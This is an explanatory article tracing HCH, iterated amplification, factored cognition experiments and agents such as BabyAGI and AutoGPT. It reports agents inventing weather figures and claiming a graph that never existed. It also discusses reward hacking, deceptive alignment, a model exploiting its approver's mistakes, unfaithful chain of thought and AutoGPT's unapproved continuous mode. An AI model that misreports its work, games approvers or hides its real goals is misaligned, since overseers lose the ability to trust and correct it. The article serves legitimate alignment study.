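# Recursive task decomposition in language-model agents, compared with HCH

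## HCH and the first tests of splitting problems into parts, 2016–2022

Recursive task decomposition means splitting a large task into smaller ones, splitting those again if they are still too large, and combining the results. Many AI agents have worked this way since 2023. One call to a language model divides the task, other calls do the parts, and a further call assembles the answer. The resulting tree of calls resembles HCH, a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In HCH, which stands for "Humans consulting HCH", a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described it in January 2016 and hoped it could be far more capable than one person while still reflecting that person's judgment. Whether this hope applies to trees of model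 calls depends on how closely they match HCH and on whether hard problems can be solved by splitting them into parts.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process in a single call. The model retains nothing between calls, so the text given to each call must include anything it needs from earlier ones. To let a model search the web or run code, programmers write a scaffold, a program that composes the model's prompts, runs its tools and selects the next call. An agent is a language model in a scaffold that takes actions in a loop until it judges a task done. When calls start other calls, a call tree records which call started which, with the user's task at the root. Its depth is the number of layers below the root.

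### The definition of HCH

Christiano's definition involves a man, Hugh, and a question-answering machine. Hugh can put questions to the machine while he thinks. The machine answers any question Q exactly as Hugh would answer Q if he had access to the machine. The definition refers to itself, as a recursive function does in programming:

HCH(Q) = the answer Hugh gives to Q when he can put any question to HCH

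Hugh therefore consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as his most precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what the person would conclude with much more time and help. He added that the definition had plenty of problems. One is that the more cautious Hugh is about which questions he considers and which answers he trusts, the less the system can do, though its answers are more likely to serve his interests.

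Because nobody can run an infinite tree, Ought, a non-profit organisation that studied Christiano's ideas experimentally, worked out finite versions. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts from a worker, H, who has 15 minutes for a short task, and a procedure f(x, n) that must solve task x with at most n calls to such workers. Each worker receives a question and a budget of calls. A worker with budget n uses one call and can divide the rest among sub-questions, whose budgets must therefore satisfy n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ ≤ n − 1. Any calls a sub-question does not use go back to the worker who asked it. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound.

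Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?". With a budget of six, the tree might look like this:

- What is 351 × 5019? (budget 6)
  - What is 300 × 5019? (budget 3)
    - What is 300 × 5000? (budget 1)
    - What is 300 × 19? (budget 1)
  - What is 50 × 5019? (budget 1)
  - What is 1 × 5019? (budget 1)

The worker at the root of this depth-2 tree sees the original question, 351 × 5019, and writes three sub-questions. The worker gets back 1,505,700, then 250,950, then 5,019, and adds them to get 1,761,669. The worker on the first sub-question sees only "What is 300 × 5019?", splits it in two, receives 1,500,000 and 5,700, and returns the sum. The worker who multiplies 300 by 19 doesn't know about the 351 or what the product is for.

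Suppose this last worker returns 5,600. The final answer is then 100 too low, and the worker at the root is unlikely to notice, because they see three products and none of the working behind them. Ought notes more generally that a mistake at the root directly spoils the answer, and that a mistake in the middle carries upward unless whoever uses the result is careful. A tree can also fail with no visible mistake at any single node, since nobody in it sees the whole. To address this, Ought suggested a command that lets a worker inspect the record of the entire tree, though it doubted that people who each see a small part could reason well about something so large.

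The amount of information a consultation can carry depends on the version of HCH. In weak HCH, every consultation starts blank. A copy receives a question, can ask sub-questions, and returns an answer, which ends the exchange. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018) explains that in strong HCH the copies can also talk to each other directly and can read and write a shared external memory. The older literature is confusing because most people used "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

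In Ought's description of longer exchanges, a worker creates a consultant, sends it a message, and receives a reply along with a pointer, a short label that stands for something larger, in this case the consultant's new state. The worker can send a follow-up to that state, go back to an earlier state and ask something else, or pass the pointer to another worker. Pointers can also stand for data such as a book, which a worker can open a page at a time or pass on unopened. Real people cannot return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought's solution was to give each message to a fresh worker, who would read the written record so far. Anything the previous worker had understood but not written down would be lost.

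*Weak HCH accesses EXP* compares weak and strong HCH in terms of computational complexity. Training towards weak HCH can in principle reach every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the question. For strong HCH the class is R, which contains every problem that a computer can solve in finite time. These results assume ideal training and as many calls as the problem needs, so they are little help in predicting what a tree of a few hundred calls can solve.

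### Amplification, distillation and factored cognition

The definition of HCH does not specify how to build the machine that Hugh consults. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method that should approximate this machine. The method starts with a human expert H and a model X, which at first answers at random.

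Amplification makes a more capable system out of a weak model, X. A human, H, breaks a question into useful sub-questions, gives each to a copy of X, and uses the replies to decide on an answer. This combination of H and the copies is called Amplify(X). Distillation then trains X to give the slower combination's answers directly. The cycle repeats with H using copies of the improved X, which makes the combination better again.

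Writing out the rounds shows the link to HCH. Let X₀ be the untrained model and suppose that distillation is perfect, so that Xₙ₊₁ = Amplify(Xₙ). The replies of X₀ are useless, so X₁ answers as H would alone. X₂ answers as H would with copies of H to consult. X₃ answers as H would with consultants who have consultants of their own, and in general Xₙ matches a tree with n − 1 layers below the root. If the process reaches a model X that another round would leave unchanged, then X = Amplify(X), which is the definition of HCH with X in place of the machine. The safety of the method then depends on whether HCH itself would be safe and whether imperfect training would get close enough to it.

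The method can work even if the splits are inefficient. Christiano and colleagues require only that H with several copies of X does somewhat better than one copy alone, and they say a 10% improvement is enough to learn from. In their example, H must choose between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. H can divide the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. To combine the replies, H must weigh benefits against risks, which depends on values as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues hope that X learns those values from how H combines the replies, since there is no external score for a good transit system that X could learn them from instead.

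As Zhu describes it, Christiano's wider plan goes beyond imitation. The amplified system also audits the distilled model at random and penalises it heavily for any sign of subversion. Further steps include reliability amplification, which combines agents that are usually right into a system that is almost always right. Zhu also corrects the common belief that the trained model contains a tree of little humans. Christiano and colleagues treat the decomposition as a by-product of training, and the finished model may reach its answers in quite a different way. The method most resembles HCH during amplification, when copies of a model work on the pieces of a task. Most later agents reproduce this stage, splitting each new task afresh, and do no distillation afterwards.

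All of this assumes that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small, self-contained pieces, each done by someone who sees only that piece. Ought called this factored cognition. *Factored Cognition* (2018), the transcript of an Ought talk on the project, describes a system in which each piece has its own workspace, where a person can reply, make notes or ask sub-questions. Only the question and the answers to sub-questions pass between workspaces, and a short time limit keeps any one person from building up knowledge that the record does not show. The purpose was safety as much as capability. If every step is small and written down, a bad result can come about only through a series of steps that people endorsed. Ought said this was far from a guarantee, but a better starting point than a system whose reasoning nobody had supervised.

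### Early tests

Three experiments from 2018 to 2021 tested splitting problems into parts with people, with small neural networks and with a large language model. The models were very weak by 2026 standards, but each experiment left a clear record of what was lost in the splitting.

Ought ran the test with people, as a relay, from September to November 2018. A programmer spent ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both some insight and a working program. The next player, who had seen none of the earlier work, then took over the shared notes document and code editor for another ten minutes. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could check automatically. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem.

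The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them, and solved four. On 25 of the problems, the chain grew longer than five people. The longest chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because one line of code set the first digit of a number to the wrong value in a record of the digits used. The line was still there at the end of the chain, when the program was too large for anyone to understand and debug in a ten-minute turn.

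The notes caused as much trouble as the code. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step, so reading them took the whole turn. The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a small job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to label their notes so that later players would know what to skip, and some spent whole turns tidying up.

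The relay is weak evidence about HCH. Ought did not measure solo players on the same problems, the volunteers had little practice, and many problems got only a few turns. The relay also passed all the earlier work along a chain of people, whereas HCH is a tree in which each person receives a single self-contained question. The relay does show that handovers hinder progress when the person handing over has not worked out what the next person needs to know.

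In the same year, Christiano and colleagues tested the full cycle of amplification and distillation on five problems in which handing off a subquestion loses no information. They replaced the human expert with a short program that split each question by a fixed rule.

| Task | Question | Rule for splitting | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does item x end up after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Ask where it is after half the rounds, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
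| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Ask for the value of each of the others, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains point x? | Ask for a point nearer to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps lead from x to y in a network? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
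| Wildcard search | What do all the entries that match a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two answers | 10,000 |

In the shuffling task, σ(x) is the position of item x after one round, and the splitting rule is σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra round if the number of rounds is odd. The sub-question "where is this item after k rounds?" can be answered without further context. A second network learned to imitate the splitting program, so the program had to run at most 24,000 times for any task. X trained on the answers that this imitator and copies of X produced together. The problems grew from size 8 to size 64 as X improved.

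X learned all five tasks, nearly as fast as a comparison model trained on the correct answers. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, but used about twice as much computation per question. Distillation mattered a great deal because none of the splitting rules is efficient when run directly as a recursive program. For example, a wildcard pattern with six blanks leads to 64 look-ups at the bottom of the tree. After training, X answered such a question in one go.

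Christiano and colleagues found that errors grew with depth even when the splits were perfect. On the shuffling task, the amplified system at one level was always slightly less accurate than the model X at the level below, because each right answer depended on several right answers from X. They acknowledged that the experiment did not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy splits such tasks would need.

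*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was a first attempt to apply decomposition to a messy task, summarising whole books. The OpenAI study used models from the GPT-3 family, whose context window of 2,048 tokens was far too short for a 100,000-word novel. A fixed rule therefore cut the book into chunks, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of those summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and repeated the process until one summary covered the book. Each step shortened its input by a factor of five to ten, and trees of depth 3 were enough for books of hundreds of thousands of words. To provide context from earlier in the plot, each call also included as many earlier summaries from the same layer as would fit.

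During training, paid labelers wrote example summaries or chose the better of two at every level of the tree. They worked from the same short input as the model and did not read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same kind of judgment from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment. However, a labeler who had not read the book could give a high mark to a faithful summary of earlier summaries that were wrong.

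For the final evaluation, two labelers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, the model scored well below the humans. Its scores for whole books were also well below its scores for any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors that build up from layer to layer. Training on the upper layers did not help much. A model trained on only the first small branch of each tree did about as well as one trained on whole trees.

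Some of the losses are easy to see in particular passages. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model call that summarised the scene had only that passage to work from, and described a marriage proposal. In a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, produced by a version of the model trained only on human examples, two of the few sentences are about a woman with breast cancer, with no explanation of why she is there. Other details are lost because each is too minor to include in a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds slowly through small signs over many chapters. The chapter summaries omit these signs, so the book summary lacks a main theme. A clue in a mystery novel is also left out when its importance emerges only 200 pages later.

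A side experiment roughly measured this loss by having a separate model answer questions about books and films from the summaries alone. The model scored 18.5 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct answers when it used the final summary, and 21.0 when it used the summaries from one layer below. Some gap is expected because the lower layer is longer, but the last step of compression did remove things that readers ask about.

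Wu and colleagues regard their method as a form of iterated amplification that splits tasks in a fixed way and omits the final distillation into a single model. Its structure is close to that of a present-day call tree. Unlike the relay, it let a person who doubted a statement in the final summary trace it down the tree to the passage it came from.

### Two objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI alignment, explained his doubts about Christiano's programme in 2018. He asked readers to imagine bright agents that each exist for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can master some algebra by evening. He then asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. No agent lives long enough to learn calculus, and Yudkowsky knew of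 no everyday metaphor that would explain the technique well enough for someone to design with it.

Yudkowsky argued that if the group succeeds anyway, its members must be carrying out the steps of a computation that none of them understands. He compared them to the man in John Searle's "Chinese room", who knows no Chinese but produces it well by following rules for handling symbols. This would also be a safety problem, because kind and careful workers can steer only what they understand, so their good intentions would not carry over to the whole computation.

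Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation and combine them in a way that adds none. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide intellectual work, and he wanted to settle it by experiment on simple tasks. He thought Yudkowsky was wrong about calculus in particular. He argued that workers can divide up anything that can be stated formally, with one person holding one condition of a theory and another person the next. In his view, intuition mostly helps people quickly reach conclusions that formal work would reach slowly, and slowness is not a major drawback in amplification because training never runs the whole tree.

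This reply works less well for skills that nobody can put into words. Zhu gives the example of translating between languages, and reports Christiano's view that at some point one has to rely on a statistical regularity without breaking it down further. For knowledge that builds up over time, Zhu suggests using the shared memory of strong HCH, where people would work rather like ants in a colony, but is unsure of the details. Ought saw the same difficulty in an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who has got that far has solved dozens of easier exercises and has a feel for the subject. People with 15 minutes each would have to replace that feel with something written down, and Ought did not know how they could do so.

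The early tests give Yudkowsky some support. The relay players who used up their turns on reading were in much the position he describes, as was the model that could not detect resentment growing across a novel. But both tests used far smaller trees than Christiano had in mind. The objection also applies differently to modern language models. Yudkowsky's agents start each day knowing only arithmetic, while every call to a current model starts with calculus, several programming languages and much else learned in training. A new call lacks information about the particular task, including what the user wants, what other calls have tried, and why.

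John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in 2022. To split a problem well, someone must find parts that really are separate and know what each part has to pass to the others. Wentworth argued that this is the hard part, and that a scheme that takes the split for granted skips most of the work. As evidence, he wrote that anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at splitting problems.

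One reply was that groups clearly do things no individual can, despite their bureaucracy. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written a good deal on Christiano's proposals, questioned the comparison between HCH and human organisations, because economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to members wanting different things, whereas the copies in HCH all want the same thing. Wentworth replied that he had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal and did not compete for credit, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thought much of the difficulty lies in finding out what matters for the other parts of the work and what trade-offs they involve, which people don't learn just by sharing a goal.

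He described another way a large tree could go wrong even if everyone in it did their best. A worker far down the tree drops the assigned question and instead sends up a persuasive argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is catchy enough, the next worker passes it on. An enormous tree produces many such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those people are most likely to repeat, whether or not they are true.

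Wentworth accepted one difference between companies and trees of AI calls. A company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, whereas a developer who has worked out a good procedure for one model can use it in every copy with no extra work. He thought that if so much depended on this difference, the proposals should give it more attention, and someone should test it on people first.

Four years earlier, Ought had suggested using the tree of workers to find the split. A worker with a hard problem first asks "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then asks a second worker to carry out the approach that comes back. With a larger budget for the first question, the approach can change completely, and a worker can go up another level and ask how best to look for approaches. This lets workers share the task of choosing a split, but the question of approach may itself be hard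 to divide, in which case the difficulty has only moved up a level.

None of the three early tests showed whether a language model could work out its own way of dividing an unfamiliar task. Researchers wrote the splitting rule in advance for both the algorithmic tasks and the book summaries. Only the relay left the choice to its human participants, who finished four of 40 problems. In the spring of 2023, programmers built agents around GPT-4 that let the model decide how to divide a task.

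## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: agents that write their own task lists, 2023

The best-known of these agents were BabyAGI and AutoGPT. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist with little programming experience, wanted to build a company that GPT-4 would run by itself, and he posted a prototype on Twitter in March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that a friend who saw the post named it BabyAGI (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Nakajima realised only then that his program was better suited to carrying out tasks than to founding a start-up. Toran Bruce Richards, using the name Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT the same spring. In both programs the model decides what to do next, but neither builds a tree of questions and answers like HCH's, which explains several of their failures.

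### BabyAGI's queue

Nakajima's published version of BabyAGI was very short, with 105 lines of code apart from comments and blank lines. The user gives it an objective and, if they like, a first task. According to the BabyAGI README, the program then repeats four steps in an infinite loop:

1. It takes the first task off the list.
2. It sends this task to a model call, which carries it out.
3. It stores the result in a vector database, which can look up text by similarity of meaning.
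4. It asks a second model call to write new tasks based on the result, and a third to put the whole list in order.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building on language models, published its own version of BabyAGI with the full prompts. The call that carries out a task receives the objective, the task and the names of up to five finished tasks. The call that writes new tasks receives the objective, the latest task and its result, and the tasks still on the list, which the new tasks must not duplicate. The call that orders the list receives only the objective and the task names. The database holds the full text of every result, but LangChain's code retrieves only the task names, so no call receives more than one result.

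LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* includes a log of three rounds with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today". The first task was to make a to-do list.

| Round | Task | Result | Tasks on the list afterwards | Place of "create a weather report" on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a to-do list | Four steps, from checking the temperature range to publishing the report | 5 | 3rd |
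| 2 | Gather data on the expected temperature range | A low of 55°F and a high of 68°F | 9 | 8th |
| 3 | Check the current weather | About 65°F and clear, with a range of 60 to 70°F | Not logged | Not logged |

The program then reached its limit of three rounds and stopped. It had made nine model calls and had not written a weather report. It had also made up the temperatures, since it had no access to the web or to any weather data. The guide describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". The two temperature ranges differ because the third round's prompt included the fact that an earlier task had gathered the range, but not the figures.

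In HCH, a person who asks a sub-question waits for the answer and then uses it. In BabyAGI, the call that writes new tasks ends once it has written them. Later calls carry out those tasks, and their results go into the database instead of back to the call that created the tasks. A worker in HCH who had asked about both the forecast and the current weather would have received both temperature ranges and could have noticed the conflict. BabyAGI also has no step that combines results into an answer. Writing the report is one more task on the list, and when LangChain's program stops, it returns only the log to the user.

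Nothing guarantees that the list will ever run out, either. If Lₜ is the number of tasks after round t and aₜ is the net number added in that round, then

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ − 1 + aₜ

In the weather example, the list went from one task to five and then to nine. Each round removes one task, so the model added five in each of the first two rounds. The list can empty only if the model adds fewer than one task per round on average. Ought's finite version of HCH prevents endless growth by giving each worker a budget of calls. BabyAGI has no budget, and its README warns that leaving it running can use a lot of paid model calls.

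### AutoGPT's loop

AutoGPT uses one repeating loop in place of BabyAGI's three kinds of call. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* gives the example of a user who wants a recipe for vegan chocolate. A first call to GPT-4 turns this into a name, RecipeGPT, a short description of its role and up to five goals. AutoGPT includes these in the prompt for every later call, along with a list of permitted commands and a summary of the steps so far. The prompt ends with a request for the next command.

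The model replies in a fixed format, with a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, some self-criticism, a short message for the user and one command, such as searching the web or writing to a file. The program runs the command, stores the result with the reply, then builds the next prompt and starts again. The loop ends when the model issues a command marking the task complete or the user stops it.

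The plan is only text in the model's reply, and the program does nothing to enforce it. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum by the programmer stevenic, follows the loop by hand for the goal "write a short story about flowers". The model's first plan was to research the meanings of flowers, think of some ideas, choose one, outline it, write it and edit it. It also included making a cover image and tweeting the story, neither of which the user had asked for. The first command was a web search for the meanings of flowers, and the model wrote the plan out again on each later turn.

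AutoGPT's "start_agent" command creates something like a tree by letting the main loop send a prompt to a helper, which runs on the cheaper GPT-3.5 model. The code in *agent_manager.py* shows that the main loop waits for the helper's reply and can send it further messages, much like the longer consultations that Ought described. However, the helper is a plain chat call that returns text. It cannot run commands or start its own helpers, so the tree stops one layer below the main loop.

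AutoGPT also sometimes failed to give its helpers information it had already found. In the flower example, it had found what different colours of rose stand for, but it did not pass the list on when it asked a helper for story ideas. Stevenic fixed this by adding a field to the command for earlier results. Stevenic then questioned why AutoGPT used helpers at all, since the main model could have made all their decisions itself. Removing them from a rewritten version of the program roughly halved the number of model calls.

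Without its helpers, AutoGPT resembles Ought's relay more than HCH. Each call continues the whole task from the notes of earlier calls, and the notes can grow too long to use. The prompt includes a warning that the model's short-term memory is limited to about 4,000 words and an instruction to save important information to files immediately.

AutoGPT also had a human checkpoint, where work stopped until a person responded. Before running a command, the program showed the user the model's thoughts and the exact command. According to the instructions for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the user could type "y" to approve the command, type "n" to quit, or type feedback. If the user typed feedback, the program skipped the command and added the feedback to the history before asking the model to choose again.

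Approving every command was slow, so AutoGPT offered two alternatives. Typing "y -5" approved five commands at once, though the model had written only the first. In continuous mode, the program ran commands without the user's approval. Significant Gravitas warned that this mode was "potentially dangerous" and could lead the program to run forever or do things the user would not normally approve. The documentation for the original version of AutoGPT still includes this warning.

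AutoGPT's prompt told the model to make its decisions without the user's help, and none of the available commands let it ask the user a question. If the model misunderstood the goal, the user had to work this out from a command it proposed at the checkpoint. Stevenic's rewritten version added a command for asking the user questions.

### How the programs failed

*BabyAGI*, in LangChain's documentation, records in detail a run in which the program went wrong, but presents it as an example of how search makes the program more powerful. The objective was again a short weather report for San Francisco, but this time the program could search the web and ran for ten rounds.

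The first result was already a short weather report, describing a sunny 70°F day with light winds and low humidity. BabyAGI has no step that checks whether it has met the objective, and it went on to add eight more tasks, including finding last week's average wind speed and drawing graphs of past and future weather. None of the logged lists included a task to write the report.

Some of the later results were wrong or misleading, but the program stored them in the same way as any others. In round four, the task was to find the average rainfall over the past week, and the result was a garbled forecast of "7-hour rain and snow". In round eight, the task was to produce a graph, but the result was a sentence describing one. In round nine, the program reported that another set of figures could be "seen in the graph created", although no graph existed.

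The program also repeated itself. In round five it found that the average wind speed over the past month was 3.2 metres per second. In round ten it repeated the task and got 2.7. LangChain's prompts suggest that this happens because the call that writes new tasks receives the waiting tasks but no list of finished ones, so it can easily add a finished task again.

The list stopped growing at 12 tasks and later shrank, but not necessarily because the agent was making progress. Several versions of the list break off partway through the last entry, probably because the model's reply had reached its maximum length. This cutoff could remove a useful task near the end, even though the prompt instructed the model not to remove any.

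Small errors could also build up in AutoGPT because each step depended on a record of the previous ones. A wrong search result or a poor summary could stay in the prompt and affect every later decision, as the wrong line of code did in Ought's longest relay. The user could catch an obviously bad command at the checkpoint, but a reasonable-looking command based on a wrong summary was much harder to catch. Significant Gravitas warned that AutoGPT might do badly in complex business settings and asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results.

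These examples are too few to show how often the programs failed, and are useful mainly for separating the limits of the models from the limits of the scaffolds. A better model would invent fewer temperatures and might write a more sensible list, but it still could not compare two results if the scaffold never gave it both. Nakajima later archived the original program. Its current README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, describes the program as having introduced task planning as a way to build autonomous agents.

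### Are agents built from readable parts safer?

In July 2023, Christiano argued that agents like AutoGPT are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He claimed that if two systems can do the same things, the one with a smaller model and a better scaffold is safer than the one that relies on a larger model. He made this argument to explain why ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous capabilities, should publish more of what it learned about agents. He agreed that AutoGPT had become popular before it really worked.

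Christiano's main reason was that people can understand the steps. AutoGPT pursues a goal by taking steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly, and he thought even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable. The designer also does not need to turn the goal into a score. A system trained to maximise a score may learn reward hacking, getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Another participant in the discussion replied that reward hacking could still happen if one model had to approve another's actions, because the model taking the actions might learn to exploit the approving model's mistakes.

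Christiano was also worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so helps it pursue some other goal later. He thought the risk grew with the complexity of the model that developers train as a single unit. If most of a system's ability came from a scaffold combining smaller models, the risk would be lower and people would have more places to inspect the work and intervene.

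He linked this to his earlier proposals. In 2015 he had described something very close to a language-model agent, and in 2016 he had proposed training models with human feedback, then using chain of thought (having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers) and task decomposition to solve harder problems. In 2023 he still wanted to use these methods to improve a model's performance and then distil the results back into the model, the same cycle as in iterated amplification. For distillation he favoured a form of reinforcement learning in which an overseer would reward the model for actions that looked good on inspection, regardless of their results.

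Christiano also thought that neglecting agents could be dangerous. If they were weak only because few people had tried to improve them, someone could later make them much stronger quickly. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later on, when fewer easy improvements would be left. He thought a day was worth more later, when the risks would be clearer. Even so, he strongly discouraged people from working on faster agents as a way to improve safety.

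In a related argument from 2023, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini concluded that language agents reduce the risk of humanity losing control of AI. Such agents store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text, which people can read to predict what the agent will do. The argument depends on the text being accurate, but BabyAGI's stored record referred to a graph that did not exist.

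Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano about where agents were heading. He wrote that AutoGPT "does not actually work" and that splitting tasks into understandable parts improved performance on almost none of the tasks people had tried. He distinguished this kind of splitting from good prompting, such as asking a model to think before it answers. He doubted the benefit of starting a separate process for a sub-problem and passing the answer back up. He expected developers to get better results from end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which they train the whole system on its success at long tasks and leave it to find its own methods. He thought such training was among the worst ways to build agents for safety.

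AutoGPT is weak evidence for Habryka's point about splitting tasks. He cited it as a system that passes answers back up from sub-problems, but only its optional helpers did this. The main loop kept the whole task in one sequence of calls, and BabyAGI never sent answers back. Their failures are better evidence about queues and long loops than about trees like HCH. AutoGPT fits Christiano's description better, since the user could read and approve each command. However, he was describing how safe such systems would be if they worked well, and AutoGPT did not work well.

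When Habryka asked for an example, another participant offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager's scaffold gives a language model a text description of the game, and the model writes code to control the player. Voyager did much better than AutoGPT at Minecraft, and its developers found that removing individual parts of the scaffold made it worse. The same participant argued that training is expensive, so scaffolds would often get passable results first, even if trained agents eventually caught up. Habryka agreed that Voyager was a good example, but he suspected that outside researchers relied on complicated scaffolds partly because they could not train the models themselves, and that OpenAI would use reinforcement learning with a much simpler scaffold.

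Voyager shows that a scaffold can make a large difference. It does not show whether hiding most of a task from each call, the distinctive feature of factored cognition, helps. Christiano treated this as a separate question in his predictions.

| Question | Christiano's prediction | Habryka's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Will models gain more from chain of thought, tools and splitting tasks? | Yes. The gap between these methods and an immediate answer will keep growing. | Models will increasingly do the work of chain of thought internally. |
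| Will it help to split a task so that each call sees only part of the context? | There is a 50% chance that it will obviously help, by about as much as chain of thought does. | He expected little from this approach and knew of no convincing example before Voyager came up. |
| How much will end-to-end reinforcement learning improve performance? | Only marginally, and probably less than training on human feedback did. | By a lot, though he was not highly confident. |
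| Will models trained this way still work in steps that people can follow? | Yes, at least on the surface. They will also split tasks into understandable parts and use tools made for people. | Less and less. Written reasoning will become a less faithful account of how models reach their answers, and code for sub-problems will probably become harder to read. |

They did not agree on a benchmark or a date, but most of these predictions can be tested. A researcher could test the first by giving the same model the same hard questions with and without room to think. A test of the second would have to compare one call that sees everything with several calls that each see a part, using the same model and about the same amount of computation. Otherwise a tree might do better only because it had more attempts.

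The last two questions are separate, so each side could be partly right. Reinforcement learning could produce much better agents, as Habryka expected, that still split their work into parts people can read, as Christiano expected. Whether this would make them safe depends on whether the readable steps determine what they do. Christiano expected chain of thought to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty as models improve, because a better model can answer them without writing anything down.

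Later in the same discussion, one participant argued that models still couldn't reliably combine even two facts without writing out the steps, so hidden reasoning was unlikely to replace chain of thought. Habryka replied that models often answer difficult questions correctly even when forced to respond immediately, with no visible reasoning. He thought they need to write out their reasoning only for problems at the edge of their ability.

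## Planners, executors and splitting a task only when it fails, 2022–2024

Researchers began developing more orderly ways to divide a task a year before AutoGPT appeared. In their designs, a program controls when each model call runs and passes each result to a call that needs it, which BabyAGI's task queue did not do. The designs differ mainly in when the model writes its plan and whether the plan can change after results come in. Their scores come from models between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than those of 2026, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing designs that ran on the same model.

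### Sub-questions in advance or one at a time

Least-to-most prompting is one of the simplest designs. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a GPT-3 model write a list of sub-questions ending with the original question. The model then answered them in order, in separate calls, with the earlier questions and answers included in each prompt. For example, the original question might be how many apples Elsa and Anna have together if Elsa has five and Anna has two more. The first sub-question is how many Anna has. The answer, seven, then goes into the prompt for the original question.

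In one test, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, after seeing examples with only two or three words. On 12-word lists, least-to-most prompting was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 31.8% for chain of thought. Most of its mistakes came from dropping or repeating a letter when adding to the answer so far, and it rarely picked the wrong last letter. Its accuracy was higher on four-word lists, at 94.0%, because shorter lists gave it fewer chances to make mistakes.

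Least-to-most prompting has a fixed plan, because the model writes every sub-question before it has any answers. The same year, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues developed a method in which the model receives each answer before it writes the next sub-question (*Decomposed Prompting*, 2022). A program sends each sub-question to a handler, which can be another model call with its own examples, a search engine or ordinary code. A model handler receives only the sub-question and its own examples, much like a worker in factored cognition.

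Decomposed prompting could also be recursive. To reverse a long list, the prompt split it in half, called itself on each half and joined the results in the opposite order. Once a list was short enough, the model reversed it directly. This let a weaker GPT-3 model handle longer lists than it could in one call. However, the researchers wrote the examples of how to split a list, so the model was following their pattern, as the small networks did in Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments.

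Khot and colleagues also compared separate calls with a single chain-of-thought prompt that spelled out the same steps. On a task of joining letters from several words, the separate calls were more accurate, and their lead grew as the lists of words got longer. This is early evidence on whether hiding part of a task from each call can help, which Christiano and Habryka disagreed about in 2023. But the puzzles divide cleanly, and each handler had its own examples, so the gain may have come more from teaching each step better than from hiding the rest of the task.

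### Planning before acting

By 2023, researchers usually compared new agents with ReAct, a loop in which the model writes a thought, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result and repeats. ReAct can change course at any time, but it has to send the model the whole growing record at every step. If the instructions, examples and question take up p tokens and each step adds s tokens, a run of k steps sends the model roughly

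kp + s × k(k − 1)/2 tokens.

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reduced the total to about 2p + ks tokens by using only two main calls. With p = 1,000, s = 200 and k = 10 steps, the total falls from 19,000 tokens to 4,000.

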